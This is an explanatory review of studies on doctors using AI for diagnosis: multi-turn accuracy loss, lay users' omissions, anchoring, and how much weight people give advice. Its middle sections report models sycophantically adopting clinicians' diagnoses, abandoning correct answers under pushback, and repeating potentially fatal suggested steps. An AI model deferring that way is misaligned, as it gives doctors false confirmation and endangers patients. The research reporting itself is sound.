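A physician who types in every relevant fact, but one at a time, may still get a worse answer than the AI-alone arm did. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 tasks from existing tests, including programming, database queries and elementary math, into fragments. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add his speed, his target and the melting. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per message.

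The 15 models averaged about 90% when they had the whole task at the start and 65% when it came in fragments. On the math problems, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, fell from 93.8% to 67.9%. Splitting a task also changes its wording, so the researchers also tested GPT-4o with all the fragments listed in a single message, and it scored 91.9%. Almost all of the drop therefore came from spreading the facts over several messages.

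In these conversations, models often attempted a complete answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own earlier mistakes. Scores in the best runs were 16% lower than when models got the whole task at once. The difference between good and bad runs of the same task also more than doubled, so a user who gets one good answer this way can't count on getting another.

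Splitting a task across two messages was enough to cause the problem, and restating the facts at the end only partly fixed it. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got the whole task at once, 59.1% when it got the task in fragments, and 76.6% when a final message repeated all the fragments. A doctor who realizes halfway through a chat that the whole case would fit in one message should therefore probably paste it into a new chat. In the cholesterol example, mentioning the catheter in a fifth message might not be enough to correct a chatbot that has already given four replies about vasculitis.

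The users were simulated, and none of the tasks were medical. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, which always supplied enough information to solve the task by the end. In a real consultation, the decisive fact may never come up.

### What members of the public left out

The clearest record of what people leave out comes from lay users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. Lay people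 often couldn't have known which symptoms mattered, so the study doesn't show how often doctors omit important facts. But it did measure how often the right answer appeared in the chat, which the diagnostic trial did not.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
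| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

Command R+ did worst on its own and had the highest figure in conversation, although the differences between models in conversation are within the margin of error. A model's score on complete cases is evidently a poor guide to what its users will see.

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in their final answers at most 34.5% of the time, so the total shortfall was at least 60 points. On average across the models, about 26 points were lost before a relevant condition could appear in the chat, and at least 34 between the chat and the participant's answer. So even in a group with no medical training, what participants typed accounts for less than half of the loss. Participants faced a hard choice, since the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third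 were right. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Physicians in the GPT-4 trials, by contrast, did at least as well with the model as without it.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

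Two other conversations differed in one important detail. Both participants had the scenario of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of inconsistent responses to similar messages, which is fair, since a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming however it starts. But sudden onset is also the detail a doctor would ask about first, and GPT-4o advised the second person without that information.

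Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the model's answers, much as the constructed vasculitis question does. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later. Doctors might well do the same. It is a reasonable way to test a source, but it makes the first answer worse.

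Missing facts account for only some of the 26 points. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a minor term in the message, in one case "Saudi Arabia", instead of the symptoms. The researchers also repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it the whole scenario but told it to use everyday language and keep its messages reasonably short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants but far less often than the models given the scenario directly. Passing a case through short, simplified messages therefore lowers accuracy even when the user is a model.

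### Physicians trained to use the model

If doctors lose accuracy because they don't know how to use a chatbot, training should help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan, led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, in which every participant had completed such training. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and judging the output. LUMS, Qazi's university, says the physicians completed 20 hours, which included learning to recognize when the AI gets things wrong.

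After the training, the researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to work on up to six vignettes with or without GPT-4o, and 58 finished. The scoring was similar to that of the 2024 diagnostic trial. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (interval 5.5 to 17.5).

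So a shortfall remained after 20 hours of training, and it may have been as large as the one in the 2024 trial. This is the best evidence so far that lack of skill with chatbots does not fully explain the shortfall. The trained physicians with GPT-4o closed about 71% of the gap between their unaided colleagues and the model, compared with 11% for the untrained physicians in 2024, but the training may not explain the difference. Physicians in both arms had received it, so the trial measured only the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians. The two trials also differed in other ways that could matter as much. The Pakistani physicians used a newer model, and those without it scored about 30 points lower than the unaided Americans had, which left far more room for improvement. Measuring the effect of training would take a trial that gives every physician the same model and trains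 only half of them.

LUMS also reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. The AI led by 11.5 points overall, so it must have led by an average of roughly 17 points or more in the other 69%. Better prompts could narrow that lead only in cases where GPT-4o had not already shown the physician a better answer.

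## How a first opinion influences the second

A doctor who pastes a whole case into a chatbot may also mention a suspected diagnosis. For example, the doctor of the man with painful toes could enter every finding, including the catheter, and add "I think this is vasculitis." The model's answer may then lean toward the doctor's opinion, even though the model has all the facts.

The doctor may anchor too, either on a diagnosis already formed or, if the model answers first, on the model's. When one starts from the other's answer, the two agree more than they would have separately, and their agreement alone does not show which influenced the other. Only anchoring by the model can keep it from showing the doctor the right answer.

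### A trial that varied who went first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better way of working with GPT-4 could reduce the shortfall found in the 2024 diagnostic trial. The team included several of that trial's researchers and used the same six vignettes and 19-point rubric. Between December 2024 and January 2025, it enrolled 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all in internal medicine.

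These physicians used a custom version of GPT-4 instead of ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers customized it with detailed instructions, without retraining the model. A facilitator showed each group how to copy the whole vignette into the chat, which should have prevented most losses from missing information. The system listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and suggested seven next steps. It could then show its opinion beside the physician's, identify who had proposed each diagnosis, criticize each one, and invite the physician to discuss the case.

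In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered without AI, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the chat. After reading the reply, they either kept or revised their answers.

Physicians averaged 85% when they used the AI first and 82% when they answered on their own before using it. Both groups were compared with the 75% that the second group scored before using the AI. After adjustment, the gains were 9.9 points for the AI-first group (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points for the AI-second group (4.0 to 9.6). The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, but its lead could be due to chance.

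The order made no clear difference to the total score. The AI-first physicians scored 3.0 points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions, account for only 4 of the 19 points. The AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher out of 100 on those decisions (interval 1.1 to 16). The groups differed by less than half a point on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

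The 8.9-point advantage is the trial's best evidence that order matters, but it is less certain than the main result. It is one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers tested it with a simple t-test, which does not adjust for differences between cases or for each physician answering several cases.

Physicians who had already written down an opinion were still willing to change it. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after the physician read the AI's reply, and fell in 12 (8%). In eight cases it rose from zero to the full four points, while all but one of the declines were a single point. As in the CORA study, some of these changes could have come from considering the case a second time.

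### Why the shortfall was smaller than in 2024

The two trials are unusually easy to compare because the cases and the rubric were the same:

| | 2024 trial (medians) | 2026 trial, AI first (means) | 2026 trial, AI second (means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| Shortfall (points) | 16 | 2 | 5 |
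| Share of the AI's lead that physicians gained | 11% | 83% | 58% |

Unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone (medians of 92% and 89.5%), so most of the change was in the assisted physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the system's design, which is a likely cause. Someone who is given an analysis of the full case and a table of the disagreements is less likely to miss good advice than someone who starts with an empty chat window.

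But neither group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the design. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% here. The graders and prompts also differed, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. A facilitator was available throughout each session. The custom system's answers also followed the same structure as the form physicians had to fill in, with diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and next steps, so good advice was easy to copy. Any of these could have helped. The demonstration of pasting was probably not enough by itself, since pasting the whole vignette had not clearly helped in 2024.

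The 2026 shortfall may also be slightly understated. The system listed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three, so the AI alone may have lost points if its best suggestions came later in the list.

The shortfalls of 2 and 5 points may have different causes. The AI-alone score comes from a sample of the answers that AI-first physicians saw, so worse advice could explain almost none of that group's shortfall. In the AI-second group, the model received the physician's answers before it gave its own. Nobody graded that advice, and it may have been worse.

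### The model repeated the doctor's diagnoses

Everett and colleagues foresaw that the physician's answers could influence the model, so they instructed it to complete an independent analysis of the case before considering them. The facilitator nevertheless noticed in the transcripts that the supposedly independent analyses resembled what the physicians had written.

To check, the researchers randomly sampled 29 cases from each group, all from the same two vignettes. When the model had read the physician's list, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. The figure was 3% when they compared physicians' lists with analyses from the AI-first group, where the model had not seen any physician's opinion. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

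We would expect some overlap even without any influence, because a competent physician and a capable model reading the same vignette should think of many of the same diseases. The 3% is an estimate of how often they would happen to agree on all three, but it is based on one case out of 29.

A larger test had a similar result. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the trial's vignettes with and without the lists that physicians had submitted, 20 times each. GPT-4o named at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs without the list and 79.4% with it. The model and the cases were the same, so the physician's list caused the increase. The model would have reached only about a tenth of the overlap by itself.

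A better defense of the model is that it may rightly judge a disease plausible once someone suggests it, even if it hadn't thought of it. Recognizing a good idea is easier than coming up with one, and a colleague who adopts a good suggestion has done nothing wrong. Lopez and colleagues also tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After reading an expert's list that contained the right diagnosis, every version included that diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The increase could reflect good judgment or simple copying, and the researchers say their design can't fully separate the two.

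A bad suggestion provides a better test, since a model that weighs what it reads should adopt good suggestions more readily than bad ones.

### When the doctor's opinion is wrong

For this test, Lopez and colleagues removed the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the expert's next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they had only the case, but the drop varied widely by model. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4, while GPT-5 with more reasoning lost between 1.7 and 4.4 and Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing.

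This was a fairly mild test, because the list omitted the right diagnosis without arguing against it and the prompt told the model not to mimic the clinician. Of the next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o still repeated 78% in at least one of 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. If a model had chosen the right diagnosis, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, and if it had chosen a wrong diagnosis, the clinician argued for the right one. The two resulting rates are the model's equivalents of RSR and RAIR, with the clinician as the adviser:

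| Model | Kept its right diagnosis | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 25% | 94% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 54% | 86% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 93–94% | 26–28% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 93% | 12% |

GPT-4o deferred to the clinician almost every time, whether the clinician was right or wrong, so its agreement is almost no evidence that a diagnosis is correct. If the model in the 2026 trial behaved similarly, most of the overlap came from the model copying the clinician.

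GPT-5 with reasoning had the opposite problem. It rarely abandoned a right answer, but it rejected nearly three-quarters of the corrections it should have accepted. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, but did not clearly make it better at telling good arguments from bad ones. It accepted right arguments more often than wrong ones by about 41 percentage points without reasoning and about 20 with it. This comparison puts the reasoning versions at a slight disadvantage, since the cases that a stronger model gets wrong are presumably harder.

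Explaining the wrong diagnosis did not have a consistent effect across models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of runs when the clinician explained the wrong one, and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of runs with an explanation and 74% without one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat an unexplained opinion as authoritative and examine an explained one more critically, but they did not test this.

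Models also respond to who holds the opinion. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 cases in stages and asked for a diagnosis once they had all the evidence. Without adding any clinical facts, they then told each model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbors favored a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the opinion came from clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

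The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers ran a check with GPT-5-mini in which only the description of the source changed. The model's accuracy was 64.9% when the source was described as clinicians and 71.8% when it was described as neighbors. The source affected accuracy, although less than the largest figures suggest.

A model could reasonably become less certain when experienced clinicians disagree with it. Fang and colleagues allowed the models to decline to answer, but the models seldom did. When clinicians' advice led GPT-5-mini to give up a right answer, it switched to a wrong diagnosis in 116 cases and declined to answer in 43. In 88% of those switches, it chose the diagnosis the clinicians had supposedly favored. Three of the four models built for medicine did so in over 95% of their switches. Most of the seven models were small, and GPT-5-mini ran with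 minimal reasoning, so the best current models may do considerably better.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 test of five models, found that accuracy fell to 35.5% when the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. The models reported about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a doctor can't rely on stated confidence to reveal these errors.

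To a mistaken doctor, the result can look like a second opinion that confirms their own. Nearly all the physicians in the 2026 trial (97% in the AI-second group) said that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. Usually this would have done no harm, because the physician was on the right track. But in 25 of the 92 physician answers that Lopez and colleagues took from the trial, the physician had missed both the right diagnosis and the steps that would have led to it. In such cases, the physician most needs the model's independent view rather than a repeat of their own list.

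The simplest remedy is to give the model only the facts and get its answer before sharing an opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that are easily swayed. If the prompt has to include the doctor's opinion, a sentence admitting doubt can help. When the researchers added "I am not confident in my reasoning" and similar wording to the clinician's message, GPT-5 recovered the 10 points it had lost to the flawed list, and it still benefited from lists that contained the right diagnosis.

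### Radiologists who read the image first

The 2026 trial can't show how strongly physicians anchor on their own first answers, because in the AI-second group the model had also been given those answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of X-rays, avoids this problem because its AI analyzed only the image, not the radiologists' opinions. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

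The radiologists who read the image before seeing the AI's findings revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with the AI. Seeing the AI's findings from the start made the other group more likely to follow them. That group reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for the group that read the image first.

The flags affected what radiologists reported, beyond the information they carried. The AI showed its confidence in every finding and added a flag when that confidence reached 60%. A finding at 58% and one at 62% are about equally likely to be real, but only the second had a flag. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share who reported a finding jumped from 20% just below the cutoff to 48% just above it. Among those who did their own reading before seeing the output, it rose from 25% to 40%.

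Reading the images before seeing the AI's answers helped radiologists avoid some of its errors, but they also benefited less from its correct answers. On findings where experts usually agree, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answers at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who read first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its answers at once were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who read first. Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, seeing its answers at once led to slightly higher overall accuracy, 91% compared with 90%. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

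Those totals are a poor measure of skill, however. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The study was also small and used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual (0.1). The reluctance to revise is more striking than the totals.

Physicians in the 2026 trial revised their answers far more readily than the radiologists, even though they had also committed to an answer first. The physicians received written arguments and a critique of their reasoning, while the radiologists saw a red triangle and a percentage. The physicians also had to state whether they were keeping or changing each answer, but the radiologists could move on to the next case without doing so. A first opinion may therefore influence the second less when the advice includes reasons and the professional is asked to make a decision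 about it, but no study here varied those features directly.

Experts can also move a long way toward advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology using weight on advice, the fraction of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves. Someone who first estimates 20, sees an AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 40 has a weight of 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51. The study treats this as moderate anchoring on the AI, but moving halfway is also sensible if the adviser is about as good as the expert. The AI's advice had more influence under time pressure, which could likewise be bias or could reflect justified doubt about a hurried estimate.

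### When the AI's label comes before any evidence

Physicians who start from an AI's opinion can hold on to it even as evidence against it accumulates. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 105 physicians online for one experiment and 118 for a second. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician saw this label before each decision and learned immediately afterward whether the patient had recovered.

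The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterward they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

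The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. The label "highly sensitive" leads a physician to treat most of the patients who have it. A physician who treats 27 of 30 such patients sees about 19 of them recover and has only three untreated patients for comparison. The recoveries seem to confirm the label because the physician has almost no evidence of what would have happened without the drug.

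In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" (78% compared with 37% for the others) and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for them and 47.2 for the others, when the right answer was zero. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and no group worked without labels, so the AI may not have caused all of the overrating. But the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings can only have come from the labels.

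The effect may not depend much on the labels coming from an AI. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels it did not attribute to an AI. In the first experiment, physicians who viewed AI more favorably were not noticeably more influenced by it.

The physicians also had some reason to follow the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, the label was their only information about each patient, and nobody had told them that the system was untested. Vinas and colleagues accept that doctors have good reason to follow an established classification until something contradicts it. The physicians' ratings are harder to defend, because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

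Following bad advice cannot by itself make anyone perform worse than the AI, but the experiments show that doctors have no general tendency to dismiss an AI. The radiologists who ignored the AI had already formed a view of the image, whereas the physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome saw the label before they had any opinion.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which an AI gave wrong diagnoses with convincing explanations. Experienced physicians remained as accurate as before, while medical students deferred to the AI more. The physicians could check the explanations against patients they had treated, which nobody can do with an invented disease.

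## Giving too little weight to advice that disagrees

Rodman attributed the 2024 result to doctors not listening to the AI when they disagreed with it. Psychologists had already found the same habit in people who take advice from other people.

### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice as weight on advice, the same measure as in the pathology study:

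weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a participant who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser who says 1830. If the participant settles on 1890, they have moved 15 of the 75 years toward the adviser, which means they gave the advice a weight of 0.2. Staying at 1905 would be a weight of 0, and switching to 1830 would be a weight of 1.

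The canal opened in 1869. The two guesses were off by 36 and 39 years, but averaging them, which means a weight of 0.5, would have put the participant less than two years off. Averaging doesn't always work this well. But when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel, and when they fall on the same side, the average is no worse than picking one of them at random. Someone with no reason to think an adviser is less accurate than they are should therefore usually choose a weight of about 0.5.

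People tend to give advice much less weight than they should. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight participants gave advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants favored their own opinions over their advisers'. They responded to the difference between good and poor advice but discounted both.

In the first of Yaniv's 2004 studies, 30 students dated 15 historical events and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Their advisers were other students, who were slightly more accurate on average. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

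The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. More accurate people should discount advice somewhat, but the better students' advantage over their advisers was too small to justify a weight as low as 0.20. Their first guesses were off by an average of 46 years, and the advisers' by about 50.

A second study varied how far the advice was from the student's own guess. Knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their guess and 0.17 to distant advice, while less knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of about 0.5 at every distance. The knowledgeable students' tendency to discount the advice that disagreed with them most is much like the behavior Rodman described in doctors. Advice reduced the average error of the less knowledgeable students by 27%, compared with 6% for the knowledgeable students, though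 the less knowledgeable students had more room to improve.

The average weight people give to advice can hide very different responses. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, sorted more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it completely or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it completely. This matters in medicine because a doctor often can't compromise. There is no diagnosis halfway between vasculitis and cholesterol embolism, so a doctor who has to name one must either keep the first answer or switch.

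### Why people favor their own view

According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. A student who remembers something about nineteenth-century shipping has evidence for 1905 but doesn't know why a stranger answered 1830. This would also explain why knowledgeable students discount advice more, since they can think of more evidence for their own guess.

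If that were the whole explanation, people would give advice more weight when it comes with reasons. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, tested this with 118 students, who answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing advice from a GPT model. Adding a written justification had no significant effect on the weight they gave the advice. But convincing reasons may still matter, as citations seemed to in the CORA study. Yaniv's paper opens with Pascal's remark that people find their own reasons more convincing than other people's, and even a detailed explanation from a chatbot is not the doctor's own reasoning.

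Two other explanations are that people overestimate their own accuracy and that they are reluctant to abandon a position they have taken. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides evidence on both. In the study, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. Half knew the food, gave their own estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates. The other half saw six people's estimates but had to estimate the calories without knowing the food, which was identified only by a letter.

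The final estimates of the students who didn't know the food were off by an average of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew it. The students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged more than half the time. They also rated their chance of being close to the truth at 56%, compared with 47% in the other group. So having an opinion made them more confident but less accurate, as the overconfidence explanation would predict. Both groups would have done better by averaging the six estimates, which gave an error of about 55 calories.

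The researchers then repeated the experiment without asking anyone for a first estimate. The errors were almost the same as before, at 76 and 66 calories. Students who had never stated a position used the advice just as poorly as those who had, so a wish to be consistent can't be the main cause. Knowing the name of the food was enough to make them use the advice poorly, presumably because people can't help forming an opinion of their own. Yaniv had made a similar argument about the 2004 studies, in which students answered privately and didn't have to justify themselves to anyone.

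Asking people for a first answer made no difference in the calorie experiments, which is some evidence that it didn't make doctors reluctant to change their answers in the experiments described earlier. A doctor who has read a case has probably formed an opinion even if no one asks for it.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

None of these experiments on dates and calories involved an AI. Doctors might discount a chatbot's advice just as they would a colleague's, or they might object to machines in particular.

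In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Yaniv and Kleinberger had earlier found that advisers in general may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

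Six experiments published in 2019 found the opposite among members of the public, a pattern now called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, both when estimating quantities from images and when forecasting the popularity of songs. But national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their job, relied on the algorithm less than the public did and were less accurate as a result.

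The two sets of findings can be reconciled. In the 2015 experiments, the people who avoided the algorithm had seen it make mistakes. In the 2019 experiments, appreciation mostly meant preferring an algorithm's estimate to another person's, and it weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. A doctor using a chatbot faces that same choice, and may well trust the chatbot's opinion more than a stranger's but less than their own.

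Research with language models has found little sign of a general aversion to AI advice. Zhang told some students that the advice came from an AI chatbot and others that it came from a human expert, and the label made no significant difference to how much weight they gave it. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, which Darrah, Cheung and colleagues presented in 2026, found that people appreciated advice from algorithms.

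People's stated preferences about advice are a poor guide to how they will judge it or act on it. Knowledge at Wharton described a study in which 72% of one group said they would not prefer a response from an AI. The figure was 53% in a group that saw the responses with their sources disclosed and 46% in a group that didn't know the sources. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with either a language model or another person. They preferred the model's advice, but the donations of those who received it did not differ from those of people who received human advice or none.

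The 2019 result could mean that professionals are more skeptical of algorithms than the public is, but it could also mean that they gave the advice less weight because they knew the subject, as Yaniv's more knowledgeable students did. A doctor could therefore stick with a first diagnosis without being averse to machines.

### How a small weight changes a decision

In Yaniv's first study, underweighting advice did little damage. If every student had given the advice 0.17 more weight, their errors would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%. They had already gained most of the benefit by considering the advice at all. But the students were estimating dates, and an estimate can be slightly wrong. A decision to treat a patient is often yes or no, so a small difference in weight can change it.

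Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a certain disease and will treat it if the chance is above 50%. An AI then concludes that the patient has the disease. The AI is 90% accurate, meaning that it reaches this conclusion for 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, so the conclusion is nine times as likely if the disease is present.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The doctor's 30% is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, the doctor should multiply those odds by nine, which gives 3.86, or a 79% chance. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and makes it possible to give the AI only part of its proper weight, *w*:

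log(final odds) = log(first odds) + *w* × log(9)

| Weight on the AI's evidence | Odds multiplied by | Final probability | Doctor treats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | 9 | 79% | Yes |
| Half (0.5) | 3 | 56% | Yes |
| Quarter (0.25) | 1.73 | 43% | No |
| None (0) | 1 | 30% | No |

The decision changes at a weight of about 0.39. A doctor who gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight has taken its advice into account, moving from 30% to 43%, but the patient gets the same treatment as if the doctor had never asked. A study that measured RAIR would count this as rejecting the advice.

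When the AI agrees with the doctor, the same low weight does no harm. A doctor who starts at 70% should go to 95% and, at quarter weight, goes only to 80%, but treats the patient either way. Underweighting therefore costs accuracy only when the advice disagrees, which is also when people seem to discount it most. (The cutoff matters too. Doctors often treat or test for a dangerous disease at well below 50%, and with a cutoff of 40%, the doctor in the table would have acted even at quarter weight.)

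### The weight radiologists gave an AI

A quarter is a realistic figure. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated the weight that professional radiologists gave an AI when reading chest X-rays. The study included 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The AI, CheXpert, had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding.

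The researchers showed radiologists each X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. CheXpert used only the X-ray. For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether to treat or follow up. Some radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Others read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeat readings show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

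Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study. An ideal combination of its predictions and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

When the radiologists could see CheXpert's probabilities, their own were about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that CheXpert lacked. In principle, the radiologists and CheXpert should have been more accurate together than either was alone.

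Hostility to the AI doesn't explain the result. Before starting, the radiologists read about CheXpert's performance and saw 50 examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% said CheXpert was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark, an ideal reader who combines the two sources according to the rules of probability. Their model resembles the equation in the treatment example but has two weights, one for each source:

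log(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(first odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent, which is log(9) in the example. For the ideal reader, both weights are 1. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of full weight and their own view nearly full weight. With these weights, the doctor in the example would go from 30% to 46% and still not treat the patient. An AI would have to be about 95% accurate to bring that doctor to 50%.

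The figure of 0.26 depends on the model. The estimate was 0.53 in a version that assumed radiologists correctly allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, taking all the findings on the X-ray into account. That version fit the data much worse, and the researchers had not specified this modeling in advance. But in all three versions they tried, the radiologists gave the AI less weight than they gave themselves.

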